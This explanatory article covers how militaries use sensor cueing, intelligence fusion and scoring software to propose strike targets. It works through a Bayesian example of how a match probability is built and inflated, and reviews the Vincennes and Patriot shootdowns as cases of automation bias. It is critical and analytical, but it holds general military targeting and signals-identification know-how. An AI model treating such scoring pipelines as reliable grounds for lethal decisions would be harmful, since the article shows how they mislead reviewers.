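# Sensor cueing and intelligence fusion in military targeting

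## How sensor reports become candidate targets

Armed forces use sensor cueing and intelligence fusion to find and choose targets. A cue is an automated alert that directs a person or another sensor to a place, object or signal. Fusion combines reports about the same object or person from several sensors or records into one estimate. Software now does much of both. It usually produces a list of candidate targets, which are objects, places or people proposed for human review before anyone approves a strike. Many systems score each candidate by how closely it matches what the staff are looking for.

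Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If such a weapon misidentifies something, the harm is direct, as a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross points out, while in decision support the risk is indirect because a person still decides whether to strike.

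Militaries have used decision aids for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always yields the same output. Newer ones learn patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to reconstruct how they reached a given output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" presupposes that the software helps, when in many instances the software seems to reduce the human's role.

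### What each kind of source can show

A tank leaves many traces that sensors can detect. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a camera can pick up the tank's shape, an infrared sensor its heat and a receiver its radio signals. One type of radar detects it when it moves, and another can image it when it stands still. Crews try to hide from all of these sensors, so the Ministry advises using several at once.

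Satellite and drone images show shape and position, and repeated images show change. A satellite image usually captures a moment, while a drone can film one place for hours. Neither shows what is inside a building or why four people are loading crates onto a truck. Ordinary cameras do not work through cloud or in darkness. Radar does, but moving-target radar shows a vehicle as little more than a dot with a speed and a heading, and images from synthetic aperture radar, which pictures stationary objects, take training to read.

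An intercepted signal shows that a transmitter was active and roughly where it was, but not who was using it. A voice recording captures the words and sometimes identifies the speaker. However, a joke or slang can be mistaken for a plan, especially in translation, which is often what the decision-maker receives.

Stored target records differ from all of these because no sensor produces them on the day. A record holds what an analyst once concluded about a building or a person, with coordinates and links to older material. It may be right, but it is evidence about the situation when somebody last checked it. If a building's occupants move out, the record stays the same until someone corrects it.

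The Ministry grades what a sensor can establish in four steps: detecting that something is there, recognising it as, for example, a motor vehicle, classifying it as a car, and identifying its make and model. The step a report reached matters because "vehicle" and "missile launcher" can look much alike once both are symbols on a map.

### One report, from detection to strike

US forces call the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It might begin, for example, with a burst of radio traffic from a wood.

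**Detection.** A receiver picks up the burst, and software compares it with known types of transmitter and logs the time and approximate location. Information is already missing at this stage because commanders never have enough aircraft and satellites to meet every request. The staff who allocate them set a priority threshold and leave the requests below it unmet, so the next wood may not have been monitored.

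**Cueing.** The detection now has to reach another sensor. British doctrine separates a tip, which goes to everyone and requires no response, from a cue, which directs a particular sensor within a set time under an agreement planners made in advance. Under one such agreement, a radar aircraft might report anything that comes within 5 kilometres of a protected site, and a video drone would go to look. In software, this can be a single database rule that points a particular camera at an area when a certain type of report arrives from it. In the Ministry's example of the radio in the wood, long-range imaging checks whether anyone occupies the area. Moving-target radar follows whatever leaves it, then cues a drone to film and identify the vehicle.

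The report meets its first filter at this point. A filter is a rule or model that determines which reports and candidates reach a person. Planners set criteria for what a sensor may broadcast, because otherwise the traffic would overload the network. The sensor does not broadcast detections that fall short of these criteria.

Civilians use the same method. *Satellite warriors*, an article from the optics society SPIE, describes how researchers at Middlebury noticed what appeared to be a traffic jam on the road from Belgorod, Russia, at nearly 3:30 a.m. on 24 February 2022. They also had a satellite image, and a couple of hours before the invasion of Ukraine started, they posted on Twitter that it was under way. The apparent jam was a line of roadblocks. The cue was well worth following even though it misidentified what was on the road, an error that is acceptable in a cue but not in a target.

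Association is the step in which software determines whether several reports concern the same object. The software converts the reports to a common clock and coordinate system, then scores the possible pairings. For example, it may need to determine whether a vehicle that left a wood was the tank that had been transmitting or a forestry truck. Some programs keep several pairings and rescore them as reports arrive, but once a program selects the best one, the display tends to drop the alternatives. A wrong pairing can do more damage than a missing report because later information about the truck is then recorded as information about the tank.

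In **fusion**, the software pools the associated reports into one estimate, using probability to determine how far each report should move it. British doctrine calls the simple pooling of detections "correlation" and keeps "fusion" for adding context and predictions, but engineers commonly call both fusion. If two agencies write up the same intercept, the result can pass for two independent confirmations, which the Ministry of Defence warns against as "circular reporting". Fusion also removes disagreement. If the radar return fits a truck and the video fits a launcher, a single middling number hides the conflict that a reviewer would most want to know about.

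Much material never reaches fusion. Traditionally, imagery and signals specialists write finished reports, and whatever falls below the reporting threshold stays with them. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that most data ends up deleted or unused, especially data that sensors collect incidentally. Evidence of civilian life is probably lost more often than evidence of military activity. A threshold set for military activity will keep an armoured convoy but drop a bakery van that visits a building every morning, though the van may be the best evidence of what the building is for. The Ministry would rather merge all the sources before anyone interprets them, which avoids discarding data early. But that leaves analysts with far more than they can read, so a ranking model is likely to become the filter.

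The software ranks the candidates by score, by military priority or by both, and someone sets a cut-off. Humans may never look at candidates below it. Someone has to test the raw model scores against outcomes before a score can be read as a match probability, which is the estimated chance that a candidate is what is sought.

As of 2018, US procedure had two checks on candidate targets, called vetting and validation. In vetting, analysts from the wider intelligence agencies examined whether the target was what its file described. In validation, staff examined whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting was optional, and commanders were to reserve it for targets with a high risk of misdescription, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. A target could therefore reach validation without any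 outside analyst having checked its description.

For a planned strike, staff condense each target's file into a brief, choosing what to include, and the commander decides whether to approve a list of these targets. For a target that may soon move, the same checks happen faster and with less information in the file.

**Strike and assessment.** The crew or controllers are supposed to keep checking until the moment of firing that nothing has changed. After the strike, a first assessment establishes whether the weapon hit and roughly what damage it did. A strike that destroys the wrong building can still count as a success at this stage. Only a later review of who and what was there will reveal the mistake, and this review also provides the outcomes needed to judge whether the scores were any good.

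### Where the time goes

Officials and suppliers often describe the gain from all this as speed, and their figures usually combine two periods. The first is the time spent gathering and moving data, which includes waiting for a drone to arrive, translating, and retyping coordinates from one system into another. The second is decision time, from a candidate's appearance on the screen to its approval or rejection.

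Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or even days "into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote him in *Beyond Targeting*, alongside the best-known figure for the Maven Smart System, the US military's most prominent software of this type: in 2022, 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That figure measures a saving in staff rather than time. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a tool whose headline number is the time it takes to produce options, not to weigh them. None of the three figures measures how long anyone spent examining the evidence.

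Much of the time that could be saved is in gathering information. Software can process more conversations at once than a linguist, who can follow only one, and people miscopy grid references. The US cycle for planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten it considerably, but found that the main obstacle was getting at the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Using software to retrieve that data does not impair human judgment.

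The total time taken to produce a candidate target does not show which part of the process got shorter. Suppose a headquarters needs six hours to assemble a candidate and 15 minutes to review it, or 375 minutes in all. New software cuts assembly to 10 minutes but leaves the review at 15, for a total of 25. A second headquarters starts with the same times and cuts assembly to 24 minutes and review to one, which also totals 25. Both can truthfully say they are 15 times faster, though only the second spends less time on review.

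Faster gathering can unintentionally reduce the time available to review each candidate target. Four reviewers working eight-hour shifts have a total of 1,920 minutes a day, which allows 96 minutes per candidate if 20 arrive but less than five if 400 do.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided the time a defender has to respond to an incoming threat among individual functions and decisions. They then simulated cases ranging from low stress, with humans deciding, to high stress, with everything automated. Public claims about targeting software rarely include such a breakdown of time.

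### How much of the evidence the reviewer gets

A reviewer's access to the underlying data limits what she can check in the minutes she has. These data are the images, recordings, intercepts and dated records from which the software produced a candidate or its score, and access to them can be full or partial. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story that Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with a fictional case. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, says that advanced militaries use the technology the story describes. In the story, an army's software scores residents from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing force, and treats anyone at seven or above as a member. A 30-year-old called Christo scores seven.

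| What the reviewer gets | In Christo's case | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| A score alone | "Seven" | Only one she already knows about from elsewhere |
| A score with its reasons | His contacts, his posts, his trips near a base | A reason that proves little, if he works next to the base |
| Links to dated sources | Each call, post and camera sighting, with its date | Stale material, or one report that the software counted twice |
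| The full recording or image | The original text message, the camera footage | A mistranslation, or somebody else's face |

Access to the original evidence helps only if the reviewer can use it. The analyst in the story has the original of a suspicious text message on the screen but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. With three minutes to review everything, the analyst looks at some of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms the rating. Secrecy can also limit a review. The UK Ministry of Defence requires that intelligence be traceable to its source even when the source has to stay hidden, so the reviewer may not have clearance to follow a link that exists.

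Airwars presents this scene as an example of automation bias, which means following wrong machine advice or missing something because the machine gave no alert. If Christo is a civilian, the analyst has followed wrong advice. The second kind of error could occur at the start of the story, where algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity. An analyst who spends the shift on those twelve might overlook a rocket launcher in plain view at a site the algorithms didn't flag.

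People also err by trusting the software too little and rejecting correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion. An officer whose system mistook a combine harvester for a tank may ignore its later, correct warning that a building on the target list is a clinic. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would have helped them catch the first mistake but made the second more likely. A recent photograph of the building would have been more useful.

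## A worked example: one vehicle, three sensors and a match probability

Suppose a headquarters is looking for one command vehicle among the 1,000 vehicles in a district. Its staff have pictures of the vehicle, earlier recordings of its radio, and a recording of the voice of the officer who usually travels in it. One morning three programs raise alerts: an image classifier working on drone footage, a program that matches radio transmitters, and a speaker-recognition program. The software attaches all three alerts to one vehicle, and the reviewer's screen shows 92%.

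The case and its numbers are illustrative, but the method used to calculate the 92% is standard, and published tests of real classifiers indicate how much its inputs can vary. The 92% can drop to about 55% even if each program, on its own, works exactly as well as its developers measured.

### The image score

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs one number for each type of vehicle in its training data. Most classifiers then rescale those numbers to add up to 1. The results look like probabilities, but they are shares of a total split only among the types in the training data. If the drone films a tractor and the classifier wasn't trained on tractors, some other type still gets the largest share.

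*Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System* (Thompson, 2006), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes simple radar software that compared each image with stored images of known military vehicles. In one sample, the BRDM-2 scout car scored 0.779, the BTR-70 personnel carrier 0.599 and the rest 0.513. The software chose the vehicle with the highest score, or reported an unknown vehicle if that score was below about 0.605. Thompson also tested it on images of a howitzer and a fuel truck, for which it had no stored match. When these two were imaged from the side at long range, the software labelled 96% of the images as BTR-70s and fewer than 2% as unknown.

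Lighting also affects how well classifiers work. In experiments with synthetic images, the Air Force Research Laboratory found that classifiers did badly in lighting conditions absent from their training data, and that adding even a few examples of each condition helped a lot. At night, the infrared image made up for the poor visible one. In the early morning, vehicles blended into the background in infrared, so the visible image was more useful.

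To turn scores into alerts, someone has to choose a cut-off. In this invented case, it produces alerts for 90% of true targets and 3% of other vehicles. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30, so a true target is 30 times as likely as another vehicle to trigger an alert. A lower cut-off would catch more true targets but also more other vehicles, and the ratio would normally fall.

### The radio match

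Even radios of the same model distort their signals in slightly different ways because of small manufacturing flaws in the amplifier and other parts, and a classifier can learn these differences. Engineers call this radio frequency fingerprinting. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recorded signal also carries distortions from the receiver and from the walls and hills it bounced off, so the classifier learns the combined effect of the transmitter, path and receiver. The paper cites one earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 85% to 9% when the test signals came from a different environment, and another in which a small change in the receiver reduced accuracy by about 20%.

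Changing the receiver can also make the cut-off fail in two opposite ways. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, trained a classifier on signals from one receiver and then applied it to signals from another. The new receiver lowers the scores of known transmitters, so a cut-off set on the old one may reject them. If engineers then adapt the classifier to the new receiver, it may give high scores to unknown transmitters.

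Yao and colleagues propose a method to counter both errors, and it did fairly well on Wi-Fi equipment. At a cut-off that accepted 90% of the known transmitters, it accepted 4.7% of the unknown ones, a likelihood ratio of about 19. But it needed a few milliseconds of labelled signal from each known transmitter at the new receiver, which a network's owner can easily supply but an army tracking someone else's radio often can't.

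The invented radio program alerts on 80% of true targets and 4% of other vehicles, a ratio of 20. That is close to the Wi-Fi result, but a military radio transmitting from a wood could give a very different ratio.

### The voice match

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run open evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, so the technology's weaknesses are well documented. A speaker-recognition program converts a recording into a list of numbers. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, describes models entered in the 2024 evaluation, several of which use lists of 192 numbers. The program is trained to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. It also converts a reference recording of the sought speaker, then calculates a raw score for how similar the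 two lists are.

Researchers usually summarise a speaker-recognition program's accuracy with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the program rejects the right speaker as often as it accepts a wrong one. At an equal error rate of 5%, the program alerts for 95% of right speakers and 5% of wrong ones, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19.

On the standard test, which uses English speech from online media, a recent system had an error rate of 0.14%. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available systems much more broadly, on 11 groups of recordings that included short clips, distant microphones, noise and overlapping speakers. The best system's error rate averaged about 10%. *Robust Channel Learning for Large-Scale Radio Speaker Verification* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested speech transmitted by two-way radio. The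 table converts some of these error rates into likelihood ratios.

| Recording | Tested by | Equal error rate | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 groups, best system | Shangguan and colleagues | 10% | 9 |
| 3 seconds of English speech, mean of 18 systems | Shangguan and colleagues | 4.7% | 20 |
| Half a second of English speech, mean of 18 systems | Shangguan and colleagues | 31.2% | 2 |
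| Heavily overlapping speakers, mean of 18 systems | Shangguan and colleagues | 30% | 2 |
| Clean speech, one system | Yang and colleagues | 1.2% | 86 |
| The same system over narrowband radio | Yang and colleagues | 5% | 19 |
| The same system, simulated radio with heavy noise | Yang and colleagues | 12% | 7 |

The invented voice program raises an alert for 60% of true targets and 3% of others, a ratio of 20, which is close to the ratio for three seconds of clear English. A radio message may well be shorter. "Moving now" takes about a second, and in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) the error rate of an ordinary system rose from 2.4% at three seconds to 18.4% at one. A new method reduced the one-second figure to 8.3%, still more than three times the error at three seconds. Language and setting also matter. On a Chinese dataset, the 18 systems had a mean error of 15.6% with three seconds of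 speech. Even the strongest systems had error rates of 20 to 22% on the tests of accent and dialect.

Narrowband radio removes most of the sound above roughly 3,000 hertz, including some of what distinguishes one voice from another. Yang and colleagues placed their transmitter and receiver close together, so an intercept from several kilometres away would probably be worse. Adding radio speech to the training data cut the error on simulated radio from 7.3% to 3.8%, but raised it on clean speech from 1.2% to 1.5%.

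Matching is also harder when the two recordings come from different kinds of source. The headquarters might, for example, compare the officer's voice from a television interview with a radio intercept. Villalba and colleagues' system with the larger set of training data had an error rate of 3.0% when both recordings came from telephones or both from videos, and 3.8% when the sources differed. With less training data, the rates were 4.7% and 6.5%. A difference in language raised the error rate less than a difference in source did.

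The programs' scores can also depend on things unrelated to identity. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) sorted recordings of a single speaker into short and long. A program that measured only identity should have been unable to tell the two groups apart, with an error rate of 50%. All the programs had significantly lower error rates, so the length of a recording was affecting their scores.

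Recognising a speaker is also a separate task from finding out what he said. *A New Era of Warfare* (2022), by the software company Primer, describes software that transcribed, translated and summarised intercepted Russian radio traffic. The software's weapons model did not recognise "Helis" as helicopters, and its location model had not been trained on map coordinates. A correct voice match could therefore come with a misleading summary of the conversation, or the reverse.

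### Putting the reports together

Before the software can combine the alerts, it has to associate them with one vehicle, which it does mainly by time and place. If the drone filmed the vehicle at 10:00 and the receiver placed the transmission 9 kilometres away at 10:20, the vehicle would have had to average 27 kilometres an hour. That is quite possible by road, but a dozen other vehicles may also have been able to reach that position in time. The software compares the vehicles by their distance from the transmission's estimated position, allowing for the error in that estimate. It also accounts for the possibility that the transmission came from a vehicle that no sensor has picked up yet.

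The radio alert and the voice alert can be linked almost automatically because both come from one transmission. The link between that transmission and the vehicle on film is doubtful. Even a correct voice match locates only the officer, who may have borrowed a radio in somebody else's truck.

Association can also make weak evidence look strong. If the software pairs the transmission with the filmed vehicle partly because both resemble the target, and then multiplies the likelihood ratios, it counts that resemblance twice.

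Fusion can combine raw data, features or decisions. Raw-data fusion can, for example, overlay an infrared image on a visible one, pixel by pixel, before any classifier runs. This keeps the most detail, but the sensors have to record comparable things at nearly the same moment, which rules out combining a voice recording with a photograph this way. In feature fusion, each program first reduces its input to a list of numbers, such as the 192 for a voice, and another model learns to classify the joined lists. That model can learn combinations that no single program would detect, but it needs many examples in which all the sensors recorded the same target.

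Decision fusion needs only each program's answer and a record of how often such answers are right. Thompson used it because it passes the least data between aircraft and needs little computing, but acknowledged that more complicated methods might do better. The Air Force Research Laboratory now builds systems that fuse both features and decisions.

The invented case uses decision fusion, which is probably the easiest kind for a reviewer to check piece by piece, because each alert is kept separate, along with the image or recording that produced it. A feature-level model may be more accurate, but it combines everything into one score, so a reviewer who distrusts the voice recording can't simply remove it.

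### From 1 in 1,000 to 92%

The calculation starts from the base rate, the share of true targets among everything the system examines. Here the base rate is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Odds of 30 to 999 equal a probability of 30 divided by the sum of the two numbers, 1,029, or about 2.9%.

| Report | Alerts for true targets | Alerts for other vehicles | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Match probability |
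|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Image | 90% | 3% | 30 | 30 to 999 | 2.9% |
| Radio signal | 80% | 4% | 20 | 600 to 999 | 37.5% |
| Voice | 60% | 3% | 20 | 12,000 to 999 | 92.3% |

Counting vehicles gives the same answer. In 1,000 such searches, each with one sought vehicle and 999 others, the image classifier would flag 900 of the sought vehicles and nearly 30,000 of the others. The radio program would then keep 720 sought vehicles and about 1,200 others, and the voice program would reduce these to 432 and 36. Of the 468 remaining candidates, 432, or 92.3%, would be sought vehicles.

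After the image alert alone, the candidate still has a 97% chance of being the wrong vehicle. Yet the developers could truthfully advertise the classifier as 97% reliable if they tested it on equal numbers of sought vehicles and others, because 30 of every 31 alerts would then be correct.

A missing alert can also be evidence. Suppose the image and radio programs raise alerts, and the receiver records clear speech, but the voice program finds no match. With clear speech, the voice program finds no match for 40% of true targets and 97% of other vehicles, a ratio of about 0.41, so the match probability falls from 37.5% to about 20%. If nobody spoke, the program had nothing to compare, and the probability should stay at 37.5%. Software that shows only the alerts it received would hide the difference between the two cases.

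### Changing one assumption at a time

The match probability also depends on the base rate, which here is set by how many vehicles the search covers. If the same sensors gave the same three alerts in a search of 10,000 vehicles instead of 1,000, the odds would be 12,000 to 9,999, and the match probability would drop from 92% to about 55%. In practice nobody has an exact count of the vehicles, and the right count depends on how the search began. If the drone looked only at 50 vehicles leaving a known headquarters, and the sought one was certainly among them, the same alerts would give a match probability of 99.6%. But if a radio alert sent the drone there, the staff can't use that alert both to shorten the list and to multiply the odds.

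Thompson's thesis contains an example of an unrealistic base rate. It measures the reliability of a declaration, meaning the chance that a vehicle is the type the software declared. In one case this was 93%, but the formula treated all six types of vehicle as equally common. If only one vehicle in 1,000 belonged to the declared type, and the rest were spread evenly over the other five, the same error rates would give a reliability of about 6%.

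**Independence.** The multiplication is valid only if a false radio alert doesn't make a false voice alert more likely. That is doubtful when both alerts come from the same transmission. If the officer's reference recording was made over his usual radio, one similar enough to trigger a false radio alert may also make another speaker sound more like the recording, because speaker-recognition programs respond to the radio channel as well as the voice.

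Suppose that 30% of the vehicles with false image and signal alerts also produce a voice match, instead of 3%. The voice match still occurs for 60% of true targets, so its likelihood ratio is now only 2. Of the 1,200 wrong vehicles that passed the first two programs in the count above, 360 now pass the third instead of 36. The match probability is again about 55%. With the same overlap in a search among 10,000 vehicles, it would be 11%.

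Circular reporting is the extreme case, because a second write-up of the same intercept has a likelihood ratio of 1. Software that counts it as another voice match with a ratio of 20 will raise the match probability from 92% to 99.6%. An out-of-date record can cause a similar error when several reports rely on it.

The match probability also depends on whether the transmission has been paired with the right vehicle. Suppose there is still a one-in-five chance, after all the evidence is weighed, that it came from a vehicle other than the one on film. If it did, only the image alert counts towards the filmed vehicle's match probability, which is then at most 2.9%. The overall probability is therefore about 74% (four-fifths of 92.3% plus one-fifth of 2.9%), but a screen that shows only the best pairing will still display 92%.

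A headquarters worried about false matches might insist on all three alerts. All three would occur for only 43% of true targets (90% × 80% × 60%), so the rule would miss 57%. Accepting any two alerts would miss only about 12%, but each search would then produce an average of three wrong candidates, and only about one candidate in five would be right. That might be acceptable for sending another drone, but it would be a very poor basis for a strike.

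### Tests of combined evidence

Thompson's main experiment tested fusion on simulated and real data. In the scenario, two aircraft each take one radar image of a vehicle from about 50 kilometres and another from about 30, giving four images to fuse. The formula treated the images as independent. In the simulated version, a random-number generator drew the recognition software's outputs from tables of expected performance. The other version used real radar images and recognition software that was already in service on surveillance aircraft.

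Fusing more images improved identification both in the simulation and on real data. In the simulation, the median rate of correct identification rose above 95%, but across all the vehicles the simulation overestimated the results on real data by nearly 10%. Thompson attributes most of the difference to the simulated recogniser, which ignored that some viewing angles produce more errors than others. Real errors probably cluster, because a vehicle that resembles another type from one angle may well resemble it from the next, whereas a random-number generator draws each result independently. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from this, because the simulated and real software also had different error rates.

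Fusing more images did not fix every weakness, either. On real data, the software correctly identified nearly 80% of BTR-70s after fusion, but no more than 70% of its BTR-70 declarations were ever correct, because it kept giving that label to vehicle types it could not recognize.

The thesis is from 2006 and covers only a few types of vehicle. NIST's 2024 evaluation provides newer evidence on what a second source adds, though it used recordings of people instead of vehicles. NIST gives each entry a score that combines missed speakers and false matches. A score of 0 is perfect, and an entrant that ignored the recordings and always answered "no match" would score 1.

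Villalba and colleagues combined several programs that analyzed the same speech. After they corrected the calibration, their best single voice program had a cost of 0.395, and a combination of four had a cost of 0.331, which was 16% lower. Combining voice with face recognition helped much more. Face recognition had a cost of 0.169 alone and 0.087 with voice. In *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025), adding two classifiers to the best one, all using the same speech model, raised the cost from 0.399 to 0.407.

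The pattern was similar across the 11 teams in the evaluation. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining sound and video brought significant gains, while single voice models competed well with combinations of several. For the command vehicle, this suggests that running a second voice program on the same intercept would add little. A new photograph would probably add more, although it too might share an error with the first if the light and angle were the same.

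### Calibration

A match probability is calibrated if it agrees with how often candidates turn out to be true targets. Of the candidates a system marks 92%, about 92 in 100 should be true targets. No single case can confirm this, because the vehicle either is the one being sought or isn't.

NIST's (2024) evaluation plan tests calibration. Entrants must submit a log-likelihood ratio for each pair of recordings, and NIST sets two cut-offs without adjusting them to suit the entrants' scores. For the first, it assumes that the sought speaker is present in 1% of recordings, so the odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio must exceed 99 before the program may declare a match. For the second, it assumes 0.5%, which requires a ratio above 199.

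Those cut-offs treat a false match and a missed speaker as equally bad. If a commander thought a false match ten times worse than a miss, the required ratio would be ten times higher, or 9,990 in the search among 1,000 vehicles. The three independent alerts would pass with a combined ratio of 12,000, but with the overlapping voice evidence the combined ratio is 1,200, which would not. Sensor data cannot determine how much worse a false match is than a miss, so the commander has to judge that.

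Villalba and colleagues show how badly calibration can go wrong even when the program itself works well. They had recordings from just 20 people that matched the conditions of the evaluation. When they calibrated the scores on the same people they had used to adapt the system, the cost was 1.04, slightly worse than ignoring the recordings altogether. The cost was 0.395 when they held some of the people back. With the best possible cut-off, the two costs would have been almost the same, 0.379 and 0.374. So the program separated speakers about equally well in both versions, and nearly all the difference in cost came from converting scores into likelihood ratios.

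Calibration must also suit the recording conditions. Cumani and colleagues used a separate conversion for each combination of telephone and video recordings, which lowered one system's minimum cost from 0.620 to 0.580. They had learned these conversions from NIST's 2021 evaluation and still had to recalibrate on newer data because the 2024 recordings were in different languages.

An army would face the same problem whenever its opponent changed radios or moved a unit that spoke another dialect. To recalibrate, it would need recent intercepts from speakers it had identified by other means, covering both right and wrong matches. If its staff learn whether a match was right only for the candidates they strike, they will have no outcomes for those they rejected or never saw, and may not notice that the system is missing more than half of its true targets.

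## Air defence with seconds or minutes to decide: the USS Vincennes and Patriot

Air-defence crews, like the staff in the command-vehicle example, must decide what a detected object is, but the object may be flying towards them and they may have a minute or less. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 US Army crews shot down two friendly jets with Patriot, a ground-based missile system. Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The Patriot software misclassified the jets as missiles, and its operators accepted the classification. Both systems can fire on their own in some modes, but people made the decision in all three shootdowns.

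### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and comments by General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military had reasons to be lenient in investigating itself, and Fogarty cleared everyone of negligence. But he also set out, almost minute by minute, where the crew's accounts conflicted with the ship's data tapes.

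On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Its route led towards the cruiser. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Much of the confusion concerned identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF equipment sends an aircraft a coded radio challenge, and the aircraft's transponder replies. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Only military aircraft use Mode II.

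| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 nautical miles away, Mode III | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
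| 6:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain decides to wait, and the warnings continue |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, a crew member starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |

The F-14 report was an association error like those in the previous section, except that a person made it. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF device, whose readings Aegis did not always attach to a track. The device picked up replies from only one distance at a time, which he had to set by hand. He set it when the airliner took off and left it for almost 90 seconds, so it was still set to the distance of Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, could have come from a military aircraft on the ground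 there, because the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. A colleague challenged the airliner again and got only Mode III, but an operator still tagged it as an F-14 on the ship's large screen.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing on details of aircraft, reported a descent over an internal voice circuit, although the readout at his console would have shown a climb. Fogarty suggests that he may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously made the data fit that belief.

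Three other crew members supported his account, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. Their memories are also poor evidence of what they saw before the launch. That afternoon the ship reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the tapes, it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

### What the captain had in front of him

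Captain Will Rogers sat facing large screens that showed ships and aircraft as symbols, with their courses and speeds. The screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on small text readouts at individual consoles, for the track the operator had selected. Rogers was following the gunboats on his display, and he normally left the readouts to operators he considered better trained to use them.

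For aircraft he relied on an air-warfare adviser sitting beside him. According to Crist, a quick look at the readout directly in front of the adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Instead the adviser passed on the coordinator's reports, later explaining that he "had no reason to doubt them". One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the cruiser was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The voice circuit was so busy that the crew had trouble communicating information.

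Rogers therefore heard that an F-14 was ignoring warnings, descending and speeding up towards his ship. This is close to the first row of the table in Christo's case, where a conclusion is given without the evidence behind it. He had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and Crowe estimated that he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

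The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. He took into account that it would not pass close to his ship, that it was not emitting radar signals and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular flight carrying pilgrims and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain's decision was easier because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it, but the information available at the time was enough for him to reach that judgement.

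### How much the altitude mattered

Later writers have simplified the Vincennes case. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that the crew rejected this output, and uses the case to show how algorithm aversion can cause harm.

The US Department of Defense report does not show the crew rejecting a correct machine identification, because Aegis did not give them one. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and replying in Mode III, as an F-14 could also have done. The adviser did not look at his readout, so he was not acting out of distrust of it. The F-14 label came from too much trust in a machine reading.

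It is uncertain whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, and Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the altitude information alone was unlikely to have decided the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles.

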